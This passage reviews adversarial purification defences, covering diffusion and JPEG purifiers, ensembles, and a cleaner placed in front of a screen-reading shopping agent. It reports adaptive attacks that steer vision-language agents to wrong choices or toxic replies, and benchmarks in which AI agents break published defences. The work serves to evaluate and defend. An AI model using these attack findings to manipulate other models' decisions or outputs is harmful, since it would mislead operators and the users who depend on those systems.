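| Gaussian | Noise and filter | 96.2% |
| Mean | Filter | 94.2% |
| SSNI | Diffusion | 91.2% |
| JPEG | Compression | 82.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | Diffusion | 80.8% |
| DCDefense | Diffusion | 69.6% |
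| DiffPure | Diffusion | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | Diffusion | 58.0% |

At 8/255, every purifier failed on at least 97% of images. The figures at 4/255 slightly overstate the attack's effect, because these purifiers also made errors without an attack. Those error rates ranged from 2% to 13% and averaged about 7%, even though the study reportedly used 500 images that every system had classified correctly beforehand.

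Keeping the classifier fixed makes purifiers easier to compare, but it also helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks built on their averaging-filter surrogate mostly failed against DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers. An operator with a private classifier could still do considerably better than these figures suggest, because in the same study, PGD perturbations computed on the undefended ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time.

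To see why perturbations transfer between purifiers, the team made sensitivity maps. They added random noise of 16/255 to an image five times, cleaned each noisy version, and recorded how every pixel value in the output changed. Each value received one of three labels:

- restored, if the output never moved by more than 2/255;
- smoothed, if it always moved in the same direction although the noise had pushed the input both ways;
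- sensitive, in all other cases.

The purifiers mostly smooth perturbed images into similar outputs, whatever the direction of the noise, and less often restore the original values. If different purifiers smooth away the same kinds of detail, they also leave the same kinds of change in the image.

The maps of every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity score, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of shared weaknesses. A positive score alone is weak evidence, because unrelated maps can also produce one. The score counts sensitive values as +1, smoothed ones as −1 and restored ones as 0. If 70% of the values in each of two unrelated maps are smoothed and the rest are sensitive, the expected score is 0.16. The maps also record responses to random noise, not to attacks. The transfer results are much stronger evidence of shared weaknesses.

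Wang and colleagues did not test random switching, but its result against these perturbations follows from the table. Picking one of the eight purifiers at random each time would let the attack succeed 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for always using ContrastDiff. Random switching helps when perturbations that fool one member don't fool the other, as with the middle pair in the linear example. At 8/255, an attacker can fool either member of that pair but never both at once, so switching at random halves the success rate.

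### Training members to differ

Members can be trained to conflict, for example by penalising those whose gradients point in similar directions. The linear example shows why this may not be enough. In both the top and middle rows, the two members' weights are at right angles, so a penalty on the angle would be the same for both pairs, but only the middle pair is harder to fool together.

Ensemble defences have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, three of which were ensembles: one trained for diversity, one that mixed networks of different numerical precision, and one based on error-correcting codes. The attacks greatly reduced the robustness of all three.

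Error-correcting codes are one of the more promising ways to build an ensemble. Each class gets a string of zeros and ones, each member learns to predict one position, and the ensemble chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions. Members learn different tasks, such as separating cats, ships and frogs from everything else. If there are 16 members and any two strings differ in at least eight positions, an attacker has to change at least four predictions. A majority vote would require the attacker to change more, so the design works only if the members are hard to fool together.

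In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) improved the architecture of ensembles based on these codes and trained the members for diversity. Under adaptive attacks, their ensembles were more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and adversarial training designed for these codes made them more robust still.

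*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) also relied on adversarial training. It tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam on five datasets. Neither ordinary ensembles nor existing forms of ensemble adversarial training reliably withstood adaptive attackers. The team reports success with a version that trains on several attacks at once and uses an optimiser to set their weights. As with most new defences, the evidence so far comes from its developers.

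Neither the diffusion purifiers in the DiffHammer tests nor the compression codec CRDR improved adversarially trained classifiers when placed in front of them.

A group of adversarially trained classifiers may be a better place to start. Wang and colleagues attacked four such classifiers with different architectures, using a perturbation size of 4/255. PGD attacks computed directly on the target classifier succeeded on 14% to 42% of images, but those computed on one of the other three succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. These classifiers share far fewer weaknesses than the purifiers did, at least against attacks on one member at a time. The next step is to attack all four together by maximising their summed loss, and to compare the group's robustness with that of its best single member.

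## Running a cleaner in front of a deployed system

An operator who puts a cleaner in front of a working system has to decide how strongly and at what resolution to clean, how much delay to accept, and how to combine several random outputs into one decision. These choices depend largely on what attackers are likely to know. The main alternative, adversarial training, is unattractive for large models because it scales poorly with model size, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes.

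Most tests of purifiers use classifiers and small pictures. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested several purifiers in front of an agent that reads a screen and acts on it. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text.

### Two tasks and two attackers

In the web-shop task, the agent sees a 960-by-540-pixel page with a product name and five product cards, and has to pick the matching card. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card to make the agent pick it. In the text task, TextVQA, the agent answers a question about a photograph that contains writing, and the attacker alters the whole photograph to make the answer wrong.

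The perturbation budget is 8/255 on text but 64/255 in the shop. People can see a change of 64/255, but two annotators still recognised the altered products at least as well as the originals. Attackers also have to expect websites to shrink and compress uploaded photos. Lin and colleagues imitated this by halving each photo's size, saving it as a JPEG and enlarging it again. Ordinary smooth perturbations hit their target on 41 of 60 pages before this treatment and on two afterwards. Web-hardened perturbations, which the attacker computes by averaging over random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, fell only from 37 pages to 31.

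In this study, a grey-box attacker knows the model and the task but not the purifier. The adaptive attacker also knows the purifier and computes gradients through it on the same page the agent will see.

### Resolution

The study's main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, uses diffusion and adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. Its official version resizes every input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model works with. On the shop page, that would shrink a letter from 12 pixels wide to about three. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, cleaned each tile and blended the edges.

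The table shows by how many points each purifier lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The totals in the last column apply if the copies are cleaned one after another on an H100 processor, and they exclude the agent's own running time.

| Purifier | Cost on text | Cost in the shop | Seconds per copy, shop | Copies per decision, shop | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, resized | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 | 4 | 1.2 |
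| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| SSNI | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

Resizing increased the points lost on text from 4.0 to 35.7. On 1,000 new questions, the losses were 5.9 points without resizing and 41.5 with it, so the development figures slightly understated the loss for both versions.

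Some models still lose a lot of performance with tiled cleaning, though. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 58.8 points on text with resizing. Tiling reduced that loss by 32.3 points, but the remaining loss of about 26 points is far too large for most uses. With SSNI and DiffCAP, the same model lost about two points or less. Operators have to measure the loss on their own model and kind of input.

### One decision from several copies

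The loss on text is only 4.0 points partly because the agent votes over 20 cleaned copies. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged the accuracy of four separate answers, which estimates what an agent gets if it cleans only once, the loss with the same purifier was 10.8 points. Voting recovers about seven points, but cleaning takes 28 seconds per photograph, at 1.41 seconds per copy, and the agent has to answer the question 20 times.

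The resized version had a vote of eight, so the comparison between 35.7 and 4.0 isn't quite like for like. But even with its vote, it lost about 25 points more than the tiled version did with a single copy, so most of the damage comes from resizing.

In the shop, the agent gives each of the five cards a score, so the operator can average the scores over several copies and take the highest. The result can differ from a vote. If card 2 scores highest in three copies, 0.2 points ahead of card 4, and card 4 scores highest in a fourth, 2 points ahead of card 2, then card 2 wins the vote but card 4 has the higher average. Averaging uses more of the information in the scores, but if an attack badly distorts the scores in one copy, that copy can decide the result.

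Lin and colleagues chose the rule for each purifier by its accuracy on clean inputs and kept it fixed during the attacks. Operators should do the same, because choosing the rule after seeing the attack results would make the system look more robust than it is.

### Why four steps can replace 200

The official Divide-and-Conquer loop runs its diffusion network 200 times. The short version runs it four times and takes about 1/43 of the time on a shop page. The two performed almost equally well. On text, when both averaged over four answers, the drops in performance they caused differed by 0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to 2.6). Against web-hardened attacks in the shop, robust accuracy was 86.7% with the long loop and 85.0% with the short one.

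Both versions hide the perturbation with the same amount of noise. The number of steps only determines how gradually the network removes the noise. The short version uses DDIM, the sampler that also performed best with very few steps on CIFAR-10.

The long loop's test was slightly easier because it used the perturbations that worked best against the short loop. Lin and colleagues also did not run an adaptive attack on the long loop. Its extra randomness might make it harder to attack, but few evaluators would have enough compute to test it properly. A page needs about 15 tiles, so computing one gradient through the long loop involves some 3,000 network runs, compared with 60 for the short one.

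### Is a diffusion model worth the trouble?

JPEG compression, rounding colours to fewer levels and adding plain noise take far less computation than a diffusion model. To compare them fairly, Lin and colleagues chose settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than the four-step purifier's 3.0 points. Against web-hardened attacks in the shop, the purifier kept 85.0% robust accuracy (76.7 to 92.5), compared with 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) for the best of these transformations.

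Those lightweight transformations had almost no effect. With no defence, the attack hit its target on 37 of 60 pages, so at most 38% were correct.

The matching is imprecise. JPEG at quality 90 appeared to reduce accuracy more than JPEG at quality 60, which can only be noise or a quirk of the 200 test pages. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise matching, since no setting of the low-compute transformations exceeded 68.3%, the figure for JPEG at quality 10, which reduced accuracy by 7.5 points. Diffusion has a smaller advantage when the website has already shrunk and compressed the photo. In that case the purifier kept 90.8% and the matched transformations kept at most 68.3%.

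JPEG can look much better than this if the attack is a poor match for it. On text, at 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% against a set of attacks hardened only for qualities of 60 and above. Adding one perturbation hardened for qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1%. The four-step purifier kept 87.6% against the larger set. An operator who tests JPEG against standard attacks may therefore see good results only because those attacks were not hardened for strong compression.

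### Estimating where and how much to clean

Divide-and-Conquer's mask added no clear benefit in the shop. Robust accuracy against the full set of grey-box attacks was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it, a difference of 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2). On 273 new pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0).

SSNI did worse than a fixed noise level of 0.175 (17.5% of the way through the forward process). Clean accuracy was the same, but robust accuracy was only 56.7% with SSNI, compared with 75.0% at the fixed level. SSNI is supposed to add more noise to attacked images, but smooth perturbations resemble ordinary image content, and they raised its estimate on the altered photo by only about 1%.

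This weakness may be specific to large, smooth perturbations. On text at 8/255, SSNI kept 84.7%, close to Divide-and-Conquer's 87.6%, and reduced clean accuracy slightly less. An operator worried only about faint perturbations could still consider SSNI if the delay is acceptable.

Cleaning only the important parts of a page doesn't preserve accuracy either. Cleaning just the product photos reduced accuracy as much as cleaning the whole page, because the agent bases its choice on the same pixels that the attacker alters. Similarly, for text, perturbations confined to letter strokes succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for those confined to an equal area elsewhere. Selective cleaning could still save time in the shop, since each photo fits into a single tile.

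### What the adaptive attack left

The adaptive attack used 60 PGD steps, exact gradients through every diffusion step, and BPDA only for JPEG. The first five rows below cover 60 shop pages and the last two cover 20. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Defence | Grey-box robust accuracy | Adaptive robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
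| The same, with more noise outside the mask | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Plain noise, 16/255 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

(The 87.5% should be no higher than the earlier 85.0%, because the full set includes the web-hardened attacks. The gap amounts to one or two pages and probably comes from the random draws.)

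Keeping the four-step purifier secret thus adds about 30 points of accuracy under attack, if the secret holds. Against an informed attacker, the version with more noise seems the better choice, though it lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. Its 80.8% needs to be tested with a longer attack before anyone relies on it, because the attack averaged only two noise draws per step, while Kassis and colleagues found that gradient estimates kept improving up to about 64.

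Lin and colleagues extended the attack on 20 pages to 180 steps with an additional restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps had not been enough. Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but the starting figure is strange because its accuracy over all 60 pages was 57.5%. Either the 20 pages were unusually easy to defend or Lin and colleagues scored a weaker form of the attack. They also left the version with more noise out of this check.

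They also varied the perturbation budget on ten pages. Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. An attack that is no more successful with a larger budget is a symptom of gradient masking, but ten pages are too few to tell whether that happened here.

The attack was stronger than a real one in one respect, because sellers rarely know exactly which other products will appear beside theirs. They would need a perturbation that works on many pages.

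### Cleaning for chat models

A chat model has no fixed list of labels, and an attacker may want harmful text instead of a wrong answer. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who optimises an image perturbation, with budgets from 16/255 to 64/255, to make a model produce toxic replies. The paper's defence, DiffPure-VLM, cleans the image with DiffPure and passes it to a model trained to tolerate noise. The cleaning is meant to turn the perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise, which the model can handle.

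Ordinary models handle even random noise badly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the share of toxic replies from InternVL2-8B, an open chat model, from 50.5% to 57.2% on a set of difficult prompts. Wang and colleagues then spent about three hours on one processor fine-tuning the model's image encoder on general and safety examples, with noise added to most of the images. Toxic replies fell to 34.5% with noise and 29.9% without, while the model's score on a general test fell from 59.9 to 56.2. Since toxicity fell about as much on clean images, the safety examples probably caused most of the improvement.

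These figures are for random noise. To judge the complete defence, an operator needs results for perturbations optimised through both the purifier and the fine-tuned model. DiffPure-VLM also resizes images to 256 by 256, which makes it a poor choice for chat models that must read documents or screenshots. Voting is also harder, because an operator can't average several free-form replies and the attacker may need only one toxic reply to succeed.

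Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed DiffCAP for captioning, answering questions about images and labelling them. It chooses the noise level as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the image.
2. Compute the image's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it.
3. Compare this with the embedding from the previous step, and repeat until the two are similar enough.
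4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model.

The operator sets the threshold by adding noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores look alike. The threshold therefore depends on which attack the operator used.

Fu and colleagues support the method with a proof that enough noise restores the original label. The proof assumes that the model recognises the clean image at every noise level, including the end of the forward process, where almost none of the image is left. The assumption can't hold there, so the proof helps only if the model still recognises the image at the noise level needed to hide the attack.

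DiffCAP's published accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, was 82.6% without an attack and 80.9% against perturbations of up to 4/255 from AutoAttack's version of PGD. Lin and colleagues reproduced both figures to within half a point. In the shop, however, DiffCAP kept only 31.7% against web-hardened perturbations, no better than no defence, and recalibrating the threshold barely helped. This is probably because these perturbations are built to survive noise. The embedding hardly moves when DiffCAP adds noise, so the loop stops before it has done much cleaning.

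### Who can mount an adaptive attack

Keeping the choice of purifier secret can help an operator, because attackers then have to choose a perturbation without knowing which purifier it will face. Artists who add protective perturbations to their pictures before publishing them have the same disadvantage. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) removed much of that protection with purifiers chosen afterwards. But attackers can still guess that an operator uses a public diffusion model, and perturbations often transfer from one purifier to another.

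Attackers also used to need an expert's time to mount an adaptive attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (March 2025) measured how far AI agents could replace the expert. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and gave agents the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to below half its clean accuracy. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the defences, and one using the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21%.

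Most of the stronger agent's failures came before the attack itself. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and made 22 differentiable, but broke only 11. Non-differentiable cleaning steps, the kind that call for BPDA, were a common obstacle. Neither agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a neural network library. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

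The figures had already risen by July 2025. In the published version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and a group of agents together broke 37%. That seems to be the latest score, but the models are well over a year old, and today's agents would very probably do better.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Much of the groundwork for attacking diffusion purifiers is already public, including checkpointing and fixes for common gradient errors. An operator should therefore assume that a motivated attacker can attack the whole pipeline, even without expert knowledge. The operator can use the same kind of agent to test the cleaner first.
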